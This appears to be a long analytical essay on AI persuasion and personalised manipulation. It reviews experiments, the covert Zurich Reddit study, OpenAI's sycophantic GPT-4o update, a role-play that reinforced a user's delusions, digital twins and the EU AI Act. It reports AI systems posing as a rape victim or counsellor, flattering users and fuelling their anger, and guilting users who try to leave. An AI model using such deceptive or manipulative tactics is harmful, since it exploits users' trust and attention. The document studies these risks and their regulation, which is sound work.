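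The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. Its conversations had about as many turns as the unrestricted AI's, but the average number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted nearly all the differences in persuasiveness. People who talked to the restricted AI also felt less understood than those who talked to the unrestricted one, but their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by almost twice as much.

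This counts against mind-modelling as the source of the AI's advantage. Each short message from the AI was no more persuasive than one from a good debater, whatever the AI understood about its listeners. The conversations with human persuaders also count against it. In most of them, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or careful questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts.

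The word limit isn't a perfect test, however. In the opinion experiments, researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, the approach most likely to suffer from a tight limit. An AI instructed to study the listener and choose one well-aimed argument might be less affected, but no group in the experiment faced one.

Making many claims may partly replace a model of the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that a larger number of claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the person. Suppose one claim in ten would change Dora's mind, and nobody knows which. Twelve random claims would have a 72% chance of including at least one that works, and 37 would have a 98% chance. A persuader who knew Dora well could send only a claim that works, but one who could write many claims quickly wouldn't need to know her.

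Whether this kind of influence respects people's judgement is debatable. Giving facts looks like ordinary persuasion, but few people could check 37 claims during a chat. Participants in the 2026 experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and the inaccurate ones were about as persuasive. In the 2025 study, telling a later version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. A chatbot that persuades Dora by making more false claims than she can check exploits a limit of her attention, even if it has no information about her.

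The effects on opinions mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still detectable. In another of the experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on donations from a new bonus some months later. A temporary effect could still harm Dora, because the buyer only needs her to stay persuaded until she signs.

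Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, expects several bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion outside experiments. He argues that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The researchers paid participants for their attention. The buyer could get Dora's attention more easily than most persuaders could, since she already reads what her assistant writes, but she has turned him down twice.

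### How much tailoring can gain

Tailoring may also achieve little because people respond to messages in similar ways. The political scientist Alexander Coppock and two colleagues reported on 59 randomised experiments with political advertisements in a 2020 paper that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. According to its title, the effects are small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". If an advertisement moves young and old people, or conservatives and liberals, by similar amounts, a campaign has little reason to send them different ones.

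Suppose a broker has two arguments for selling a family firm, one about money and one about having more free time. There are two equally common kinds of owner. Each argument moves one kind by 10 + d points and the other by 10 − d. A broker who knows nothing about the owners moves them by 10 points on average, whichever argument he uses. If he can tell which kind an owner is with probability a, and chooses the argument accordingly, the average becomes

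a(10 + d) + (1 − a)(10 − d) = 10 + d(2a − 1)

so tailoring gains him d(2a − 1) points.

| How much responses vary | Gain if he is right 60% of the time | Gain if he is always right |
|---|---|---|
| 11 points or 9 (d = 1) | 0.2 | 1 |
| 12 points or 8 (d = 2) | 0.4 | 2 |
| 18 points or 2 (d = 8) | 1.6 | 8 |

When people respond almost alike, as in the first row, even perfect knowledge of every owner adds only one point. In the second row, slightly larger differences and rather poor guesses would produce roughly the gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025. But a broker would also get that gain by being right only 55% of the time if d were 4.3, or by always being right if d were only 0.43.

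We therefore can't tell from the measured gain whether people respond alike or the chatbots knew too little about them. Better models of people won't help a manipulator much if people respond alike, but they could help a lot if the chatbots knew too little. The weak results that Peng and colleagues got from digital twins suggest that machines still miss most of what makes one person different from another.

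The 2026 experiments provide some evidence that people respond alike, though this evidence concerns the AI's lead over human persuaders, not its total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues examined 14 characteristics of the listeners, and only their prior opinion on the issue and their knowledge of it clearly affected the size of the lead. The lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed and 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive, perhaps because supporters had less room to move. Knowing someone's starting opinion could therefore help a campaign decide whom to talk to, even if it should then say the same thing to everyone.

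Comparisons between groups can also miss differences between individuals. An argument about what Dora's late father wanted might sway her strongly but barely affect other owners of her age and income. So Coppock's finding is a good reason to doubt that tailoring arguments to demographics works, but a much weaker reason to doubt that tailoring them to twelve years of someone's messages would.

### Predicting how far a belief will move

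A manipulator would have to predict such individual differences to exploit them. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict changes in real people's beliefs. Each of their 1,035 participants chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and filled in a long questionnaire about their background, personality, moral values and goals. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked with GPT-4o for at least five turns, and rated it again.

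In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim that was harmful to the participant, such as selling them something or making them more dependent on it. In others, it had a hidden aim of benefiting the participant, or no hidden aim. Some versions of the chatbot also had the participant's questionnaire answers. Participants' odds of moving towards a harmful belief were twice as high when the hidden aim was harmful.

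The researchers first tried existing methods for detecting manipulation in text, but nearly all of them were useless for predicting how far a belief had moved. The best, a simple rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the change. Counting recognisable manipulative tactics is a poor measure of harm, because a chatbot can use them without changing someone's mind, or change it without using any.

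Next, four language models read each conversation and the person's first rating, and predicted the second. Their predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Some of this success may come from the first rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points but can fall much further. The average error was also large, typically about 15 points.

The models then made the same predictions with the participant's profile added. The correlation changed by less than 0.01 for three of the four models and rose from 0.384 to 0.424 for the fourth, DeepSeek-V3.1. So even a fairly detailed description of someone's personality and values helped little in predicting how a particular conversation would affect them. The conversation may already have contained whatever was useful in the profile, since people reveal a good deal about themselves when they ask for advice.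 But the buyer would have to choose his message before Dora answered it, so he couldn't use what her answer revealed.

### Choosing a reply before sending it

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used a simple form of the rehearsal that worried McIlroy-Young and colleagues. Hackenburg's team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, the predictor scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. The company's program would use p̂ to pick a message for Dora in much the same way.

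Choosing among candidate replies increased persuasion, at least for weaker chatbots. It raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Leading commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter. The selection also made the open models slightly less accurate.

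The predictor was a population model. One version also used each participant's initial opinion, reasons and demographic details, which made it more like a model of the individual, but this personalisation added less than a point. Most of the benefit came from modelling what persuades people in general. The predictor scored one reply at a time and couldn't simulate a person's responses as a digital twin could, so it couldn't be used to rehearse a whole campaign of messages.

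A fair test of rehearsal on twins would need an extra control group. Researchers could make a twin of every participant and try a hundred messages on each twin. Half the participants would get the message that worked best on their own twin, and the other half would get the message that worked best on a stranger's. If both groups changed their opinions by the same amount, the twins would have been no more useful than a population model.

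## Reports from systems in use

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike the participants in those experiments, didn't know they were taking part in research. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing, even in part, can award it a "delta".

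### The Reddit experiment

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes three versions of their program. The generic version received only the title and text of a post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a separate language model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on delta-winning comments to match the forum's style. The researchers randomly assigned one version to each post. That version produced 16 replies, another language model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account run by the researchers posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes.

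The personalised version thus carried out all four steps of the buyer's scheme on real people. But its profile of each person was crude, consisting of five guesses and nothing about how the person reasons.

| Who replied | Replies that won a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised version | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic version | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Version trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
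| Ordinary forum users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The draft emphasises the gap between the program and the forum's users, and places the personalised version in the 99th percentile of those users. The difference between the personalised and generic versions, shown in the first two rows, is better evidence of a profile's value. It is 1.2 percentage points, or about two deltas if each version answered a third of the 478 posts in the analysis. A rough margin of error for the difference runs from 7 points in favour of the generic version to 9 points in favour of the personalised one. The researchers would have needed about 16,000 posts for each version to detect a true difference of 1.2 points reliably. Their result is compatible with a profile that has no effect and with one that raises the success rate by half.

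The third version's low score is odd, because learning from successful comments should help. But that version used only GPT-4o, while the other two used a mixture of three language models, so the choice of model may explain the gap.

### Why the program may have beaten people

The difference between the program and ordinary users is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure only skill at arguing. One problem is that the researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts the program answered, because those posts had since disappeared from the forum. In the remaining 478, the three versions together won about 70 deltas, or 15%. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the rate would drop to 6.6%, which is still more than double the users' rate.

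The program also benefited from submitting the best of 16 attempts and skipping any post that required knowledge of events after 2023, whereas the users' figure includes every hasty reply. The researchers found that answering quickly didn't explain the program's lead.

The moderators' announcement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), also lists comments in which the program falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People have good reason to give weight to first-hand experience. Inventing such experience exploits that habit without any information about the reader, so this kind of manipulation does not require a model of the person.

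*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the program's comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. A language model labelled the comments, and people checked samples of its work. The program claimed an identity in 43% of the comments, appealed to personal experience in 65%, and cited outside sources such as laws or research in 75%. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most comments by humans make no claim to authority.

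Jaidka and Ahmed also report that 46% of comments "targeted" an identity, but this isn't clear evidence of personalisation, because their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers or American tourists. The released archive doesn't record which version of the program produced each comment, so nobody can use it to find out whether the guessed profiles changed what the program wrote.

According to the draft, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments, but this is weak evidence that nobody suspected it. The moderators had to explain in their announcement that the forum's Rule 3 wouldn't stop people from discussing the fake accounts there, which suggests that users normally had to keep such suspicions out of their comments. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service before the moderators disclosed the experiment.

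A delta is an imprecise measure of a changed mind. Giving one takes almost no effort, and it doesn't show how far the poster's opinion moved or whether it moved back the next day. Some forum members also asked how the researchers could know that the posters were human.

### How the results came to be withdrawn

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators objected to the deception and profiling, and asked the university to prevent publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop coming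 to the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots.

The researchers answered that asking for consent would have made the study impossible, that they had read every comment before posting it, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. A university ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. A university spokesperson says in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules, but that its advice wasn't binding. The moderators say that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that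 the users had given informed consent.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. At first it defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief legal officer then said the company would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. They also apologised and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

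The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum. That method deceives nobody, but it can't show how the original posters would have reacted to the new arguments. The Zurich draft is the only test of a profile on people who were discussing their own opinions and didn't know they were in an experiment. It has not been peer reviewed, and the data behind its percentages is not available, so it is best treated as weak evidence that guessing five facts about a person adds little to an argument's persuasiveness.

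### An update that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, the day before the Reddit announcement, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, not only by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger, urging them towards impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

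The company traced this to its training. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's explanation that it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". If Dora tells ChatGPT about the quarrel with her brother, a reply that takes her side will probably get a thumbs-up that evening. Asking what he might have meant could spare her a month of not speaking to him, but she is unlikely to come back in a month and rate that reply.

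Williams and colleagues had produced similar behaviour by training models on simulated users' ratings. OpenAI did so by accident, in a product that had 500 million weekly users according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had led just one user in 100,000 to act on an impulse that would otherwise have passed, it would still have affected 5,000 people.

OpenAI's account is fairly specific, and its admission of fault makes it more believable, although the company has an interest in presenting the episode as a mistake that it quickly corrected. The programmer Simon Willison had found the company's first statement thin but was much happier with the second. In *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) compared it to the reports that engineers publish after an outage, except that the fault was in the chatbot's personality. The company describes the chatbot's behaviour but not how many people acted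 differently because of it.

Jaidka and Ahmed summarise a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading models affirm users' actions substantially more often than people do. This affirmation made users less willing to repair a damaged relationship and more convinced that they had been right. For someone in Dora's position, it could turn a passing quarrel into a lasting one and leave her more open to an offer for her share.

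None of this requires a detailed model of Dora. The updated model was the same for everyone and had learned that people in general like agreement. The only personal information it used was what the user had just typed. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted to make users angrier or more impulsive, so the case fits what Carroll and colleagues call an incentive much better than it fits intent. It may still be manipulation in Noggle's sense, because fuelling anger can leave someone angrier than the facts warrant.

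### A chatbot that remembers

A chatbot that keeps notes on its users can draw on more than their latest message. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, imagines a nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her exhaustion and the cost of her divorce. The hospital is short of staff and offers extra shifts at a reduced rate, and she asks the chatbot whether to take them. The hospital pays for the chatbot, which has the information to pick the argument most likely to persuade her.

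Like Dora, the nurse has an adviser that has access to her secrets and serves someone else. But the nurse is invented, and Lachman gives no real case of a company doing this. Part of his evidence is the misreported 65% figure for personalised content. He also notes that companies such as Meta and IBM are exploring how AI can tailor advertisements. This shows commercial interest, but it doesn't show that anyone has sold the contents of a private conversation.

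Memory could influence someone like the nurse in two ways. The chatbot could use its notes when it writes an answer, or the company could use them to choose which advertisement to show beside a neutral answer. ChatGPT lets people turn its memory off, so she could roughly test for the first by asking the same question several times with memory on and several times with it off, and seeing whether the advice changes. She can't test for the second this way, because only the company can see what information its advertising system received.

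Some of the tactics Lachman describes don't need memory. He cites research in which chatbots appealed to guilt, or hinted that users would miss something, when users tried to say goodbye. Guilt at leaving a conversation is common enough that a program can exploit it in a stranger, as with Uber's message to its drivers.

### A role-play that stopped being one

A published conversation shows how far a chatbot can draw someone in with very little information about him. On 1 July 2025, a man using the free version of ChatGPT, probably running GPT-4o, opened with a short prompt that seems to come from an online community built around a mystical chatbot persona. ChatGPT began to answer as though from a deeper layer of itself. When he asked what it knew about him, it gave him a cold reading, a fortune-teller's technique of making statements that feel personal but fit most people.

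Cold reading works with hardly any information. If a fortune-teller makes five statements that are each true of 80% of people, and the statements are independent, then the chance that at least four of them fit a random stranger is

5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.74

Three in four people would find the reading mostly right. ChatGPT may have had stored notes on this man, but he had told it very little in the conversation.

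ChatGPT then turned one of his childhood memories into a myth, inventing most of the details. Over many exchanges it introduced lost parts of his personality and invited him to take each one back with a small ritual. The later rituals were meant to change him, partly by making him more accepting of magical thinking. In the second half of the conversation he expressed delusional beliefs. He had trouble paying for his housing, and ChatGPT assured him that he could summon material support. He became afraid that others had broken into the chat and stolen his rituals. He also published code and a video for the project, and started a fundraising page that raised nothing. The transcript can't show whether he was ill, or what he had believed before July.

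Readers of the transcript disagree about who was steering the conversation. Some think ChatGPT worked step by step to change how the man saw himself until he would act on its behalf. They point to the steady escalation and to another user's prompt, which sets out a strikingly similar procedure and calls for disguising it as spirituality. ChatGPT also described a tightness in the throat that the man had not yet mentioned but later complained of.

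Others think that he steered it himself, without realising. ChatGPT did not readily take on a character at first. He then suggested that it guess things about him, which nudged it towards playing a mystic, and it kept going because he seemed to enjoy the result. They think ChatGPT was improvising a story, with no aim beyond continuing it, and that he forgot it was a story.

The second explanation accounts well for the opening of the conversation and needs fewer assumptions about what goes on inside ChatGPT. But once the man had begun to believe the story, ChatGPT could do him as much harm by continuing to improvise as by scheming. A human partner would probably have noticed that he believed it and stopped.

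His wishes don't explain everything either, because the same prompt had different effects on different models. With memory turned off, the later ChatGPT 5 produced a similar character but was more careful to present it as fiction. One version of GPT-4o, accessed through OpenAI's interface for programmers, mostly ignored the prompt. Another responded like a therapist and, with its randomness turned up, almost like a hypnotist. So the way a company trains its model affects how readily this kind of role-play starts. These trials were few and informal, but anyone could repeat them on a larger scale.

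### Delusions and long conversations

Journalists have described more serious cases. Soon after the GPT-4o update, Rolling Stone wrote about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the withdrawal, notes that such cases predated the update but argues that the update made them much worse. In the New York Times, Kashmir Hill wrote about people who spiralled after asking a chatbot questions, and her article prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on sycophancy at OpenAI.

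These reports make it plausible that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a delusion. A friend who hears that strangers are stealing someone's rituals will usually express some doubt. A chatbot that treats the claim as true removes this ordinary check on a false belief, and it can do so at any hour, for as long as the person keeps writing. The conversation looks personal because it is full of the user's own fears and phrases, but the chatbot can pick these up from what the user writes, without having to predict how the user will react.

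The commentary's author says he would like to know how often this happens. Some of these people might have become deluded anyway. Suppose one person in 10,000 develops delusions each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Among 500 million ChatGPT users, that would be 50,000 people a year, or nearly 1,000 a week. Some would talk to ChatGPT about their new beliefs, and their transcripts would look alarming even if the chatbot had made no difference.

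The faulty update was close to an experiment, because the model changed suddenly while its users stayed much the same. OpenAI could compare how often ChatGPT endorsed users' delusional beliefs in the days before and after 25 April. It could then check whether people whose beliefs were endorsed returned to the subject more often than people whose beliefs weren't. Three or four days are too short to see a delusion develop from nothing, but they might be long enough to see whether the update strengthened existing ones.

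### Telling the cases apart

These reports describe three different processes. In deliberate targeting, somebody gives a system a goal, and the system selects messages that serve that goal. In mirroring without a goal, training has made a chatbot go along with whatever its user brings to it. In self-persuasion, users mostly convince themselves, and the chatbot mainly supplies the words, as a diary or a pack of tarot cards might.

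The Reddit experiment was deliberate targeting, by the researchers' own description. The GPT-4o update was an example of mirroring, if OpenAI's account is right. The man's conversation was somewhere between mirroring and self-persuasion, unless ChatGPT had a plan. Most of the delusion cases can't be classified from press reports, because a few quoted lines don't show who introduced an idea or what came before it.

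How much information a system has about a person is separate from whether anyone is targeting them. The Reddit program had a goal and a profile of five guesses. A chatbot that talks with someone for weeks may have no goal but have far more of that person's own words to draw on. The worst case would combine targeting with that much information, as the buyer's scheme does, but none of these reports documents such a case.

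Each process should leave different traces:

| | Deliberate targeting | Mirroring | Self-persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's records | A goal, and a way of choosing messages to serve it | No goal for the user, but training that rewards approval | Neither is necessary |
| Who brings in new beliefs | Mostly the system | Mostly the user, and the system agrees | The user, or the system at the user's request |
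| A user with the opposite view | The system still pushes towards its goal | The system agrees with that view too | The outcome depends on what the user wants |
| A user who loses interest | The system tries to win the user back | The system drops the subject | The process stops |

A complete transcript with dates would settle the question in the second row in many cases. For example, ChatGPT mentioned the throat tightness first, which is slight evidence against pure self-persuasion. But this doesn't prove targeting, because the man had asked ChatGPT for guesses.

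Researchers could also rerun the conversation by sending the man's opening messages to the same version of the model a few hundred times and checking whether the story usually developed in the same direction. After a few exchanges his real messages would no longer fit the new replies, so the researchers would have to restart from several points in the original transcript. If the model nearly always moved towards rituals and a public project, he can't have been the only influence on the story. If the story developed differently each time, his encouragement probably mattered more.

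Comparisons between users are harder to interpret. Other people in similar conversations have started websites, forums and manifestos with remarkably similar themes, often including spirals. The similarity may mean that chatbots do more than mirror their users, since themes that came only from users ought to vary as much as the users do. But people also share opening prompts, so they may only have copied one another. Comparing people who used a shared prompt with people who arrived at such a conversation without one would help distinguish these explanations.

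None of these tests would show whether information about the particular person made a difference. As with digital twins, that requires a comparison with a stranger's data. The Zurich team could have made this comparison by adding a fourth version of their program that received another poster's profile.

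## Laws, developers' limits and technical protections

An inspector who read every message Dora received would find nothing wrong with the note about falling sales, because it is true and polite. He would need the company's records to learn why it came on the evening of a quarrel. He might do better to check the earlier steps. The company has to collect Dora's messages, learn a model from them and search for a message before it can deliver one, and stopping any of these steps would protect her.

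### Limiting what the machine knows

Data protection law governs the first step, collecting personal data. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* state that following this law's rules on transparency, fairness and data minimisation (collecting no more than a purpose requires) may help to prevent harmful personalised manipulation. Italy has enforced this kind of law, imposing a €5 million fine over the companion chatbot Replika, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. However, the faults included poor age checks, and the case offers little evidence about manipulation.

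The EU has stricter rules for political advertising. Campaigns can target people online only with data they collected from those people, and only with explicit consent. They can't use sensitive categories of data for profiling at all. These rules don't protect Dora, because the buyer isn't a political campaign and she willingly gave the assistant access to her mail.

An assistant could also store fewer of its user's messages. When Park and colleagues removed four-fifths of the interview, their interview-based copies lost less than half of the accuracy the interview had added. A limit on Dora's stored messages would therefore probably have to be severe to make her much harder to predict, at least on survey questions.

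Even an assistant that had to delete its notes after a day would still have a record of this evening's quarrel, the one fact that matters here. It would also have lost the note that Dora's accountant is on holiday, which is the kind of thing she wants an assistant to keep. A more useful rule would let the assistant keep its notes but stop the program that chooses offers from reading them. Dora couldn't check that the company obeyed this rule, so somebody would have to inspect its systems.

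### A twin in the wrong hands

Dora might one day have a digital twin that drafts replies in her manner or reminds her how she has decided before. *Evil Digital Twin, Too*, a 2025 presentation by the security researchers Sawyer and Canham at the Black Hat security conference, describes such a twin as a model that mirrors and forecasts a person's physical, cognitive or behavioural states and is continually updated with new data. Sawyer and Canham warn that a twin that predicts someone's decisions may also change them, and that one meant to improve a person's performance may also degrade it.

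An attacker who got hold of Dora's twin wouldn't need to collect her data or build a model of her, and could test messages on the twin without her seeing them. He could do more damage by altering it. Dora might ask the twin what she would normally think of an offer like the buyer's, and take the answer as her own settled view. That would be harder to resist than a salesman's opinion, because she has little reason to distrust what she believes is her own judgment.

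Sawyer and Canham predict that within about two years, salespeople will use twins and fraudsters will use twins of senior executives to deceive them. They point out that their 2023 predictions came true in 30 months instead of the five years they had allowed. But those predictions were mostly about broad trends, such as more phishing emails and more persuasive language models, and included no case of someone using a victim's own twin against them.

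Their demonstration is a twin of John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, made from public records of what he has said and written. They left its knowledge a year out of date so that they could compare its votes with his on six recent disputes. The slides give no score, and six votes would prove little, since random guessing would get at least five right about 11% of the time. A good score would also show only that the twin could predict Roberts, not that it could change his mind.

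The obvious protection is to guard a twin as carefully as a bank account, or not to make one. Sawyer and Canham also suggest that security workers who don't want machines to copy them could generate garbage data. False data may well harm a model more than missing data does. Dora could try this by writing false messages, but they would also confuse the people she writes to, such as her accountant.

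### Restraining the search

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. The European Commission explains that developers may experiment at this stage with techniques that could count as manipulative in a consumer product. So the company could probably rehearse on a copy of Dora while it was building the assistant, as long as it obeyed data protection law. The exemption ends when the company releases the product, and it doesn't cover tests on people in real-world conditions.

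Developers could instead change what a search looks for, by penalising a system when it changes its user's preferences. In the earlier example of a news app, an alarming story raised Dora's chance of clicking on such stories from 0.4 to 0.9. Suppose the app's reward is now

reward = clicks − λ × (change in her chance of clicking)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Over two days, making Dora anxious gained the app 0.1 of a click, and the change in her was 0.5, so any λ above 0.2 makes it unprofitable. Over ten days it gained 2.5 clicks, so λ has to be above 5. A penalty that works for a program that plans two days ahead can fail for one that plans further.

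The penalty also applies equally to all changes. If the story about bankrupt firms were accurate and led Dora to ask her accountant an overdue question, the app would be penalized as much for informing her as for frightening her. To separate the two, the company would have to decide which changes in a person are legitimate, which returns to the old argument about what manipulation is. It would also have to estimate what Dora would have come to like without the app, and that requires a better model of her than it had before.

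The penalty wouldn't apply to the timed note, which exploits anger Dora already feels and needn't change her preferences. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained worked the same way, by finding users who already rewarded bad advice. A penalty on changing people's preferences would therefore protect Dora from the news app but not from the buyer.

### Thresholds before release

A developer can also measure how good a model is at manipulation before anyone uses it. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a level of ability that is supposed to trigger further precautions. OpenAI, by contrast, decided in 2025 to stop tracking persuasion as a separate risk.

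There is a reasonable case for either choice. A model's persuasive skill carries over to every product that uses the model, and its effects are much easier to measure in an experiment than after release. Hackenburg and colleagues found differences of several points between models and between training methods, so researchers can use such tests to distinguish more persuasive models from less persuasive ones. But persuasiveness rises gradually, and it isn't obvious whether a company should worry at ten points of opinion change or at twenty. Persuasive skill also has beneficial uses, such as helping someone stop smoking.

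A threshold for ability would miss some of the most important cases. The GPT-4o update that flattered users and encouraged their impulses came from ordinary training on approval, and nobody has suggested that it needed a leap in persuasive skill. The timed note needs even less skill, since a clerk could have written it. It is dangerous because the assistant knows about the quarrel and works for the buyer, and a company that tests the model on its own would not discover either fact. Thresholds seem useful as a warning that models in general are becoming more persuasive, but they can't replace checks on particular products.

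Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that EU law requires providers of the most advanced models to address harmful manipulation, whatever their own policies track. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises AI, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

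### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems from the market and from use if they employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and meet two further conditions. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

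The Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques, so it could not have applied to the note, since Dora reads every word of it. The European Parliament had the other techniques added, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains.

Under the final text, the note probably counts as purposefully manipulative. The European Commission includes techniques that exploit situations in which people are easier to influence. In one of its examples, which is very close to Dora's case, a system secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The company might not be able to defend the note by saying it was true, because the Commission points to a ruling under consumer law that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

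The company also can't defend itself by showing that nobody meant to manipulate Dora. The ban covers systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or because users rated such techniques highly. The Commission's guidance cites Carroll and colleagues on this point and draws on their distinction between incentive and intent. A company has more of an excuse if it had taken proper precautions and the manipulation was incidental.

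Distortion is harder to prove. A regulator would have to show a plausible link between the timing and Dora's signature, and nobody can observe what she would have done on a calmer evening. The company's estimates would help. If p̂ was 4% on ordinary evenings and 20% after a quarrel, and the program waited for a quarrel, that is good evidence of the program's objective. It is weaker evidence of the effect, because searches tend to pick messages whose effect the model overestimates. However, the law covers systems whose objective is distortion even if they don't achieve it, so evidence of the objective may be enough for this test.

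Under consumer law, regulators normally consider how a practice would affect an average person who is reasonably well informed and careful. Such a person might ignore a note about falling sales. When manipulation is highly personalised, the European Commission allows regulators to consider its effect on a specific individual instead. Without that exception, a company could escape the law by exploiting a weakness that only Dora has.

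The buyer could easily escape on the last test, which requires significant harm. Suppose Dora's share is worth €300,000. If he gets it for €200,000, she suffers a large loss that she can't reverse, and both its size and its permanence count towards significant harm. If he pays the full price, she loses a place in the family business but may be no poorer, and a regulator would struggle to call that significant harm.

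Article 5 probably also doesn't cover small losses spread over many people. A shop that used customers' moods to overcharge a million of them by €10 each would take an extra €10 million. But the Commission wants the effect on each individual to be significant, so the practice in its own example of the emotional shoppers might be manipulative but legal under Article 5. EU consumer law could still apply, because it has no such threshold.

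Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For the ban to apply, there must also be material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. Recent unemployment or heavy debt can qualify as a specific situation. Loneliness and personal grievances don't, because anyone can experience them, although exploiting them may still fall under point (a). The European Commission adds that a "specific" situation doesn't mean a unique individual characteristic.

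Point (b) therefore doesn't cover Dora's anger at her brother. It also doesn't cover most of what a digital twin would be useful for, since a manipulator doesn't need a twin to learn that someone is old or in debt. Only point (a), which has an extra test, covers the person-specific weaknesses that Susser and colleagues worried about.

| Case | Manipulative technique? | Significant harm? | Covered by point (b)? |
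|---|---|---|---|
| Timed note, share sold far below its value | Probably | Probably | No |
| Timed note, share sold at full price | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Open daily reminders | Possibly, if she can't resist them | Depends on the price | No |
| €10 overcharges timed to shoppers' moods | Probably | Probably not | No |
| Costly insurance aimed at an old man's failing memory | Probably | If the loss is large | Yes, if the loss is large |

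The open reminders might fall under the ban because it covers influence that people notice but can't control or resist. This is consistent with leaving secrecy out of the definition of manipulation. But all these answers are uncertain, because the guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, on the grounds that breaking them interferes most with other people's freedoms and leads to the highest fines. A narrow interpretation favours the company in a doubtful case like Dora's.

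### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban took effect in February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it applied only from August 2026. National authorities are responsible for most of the enforcement. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

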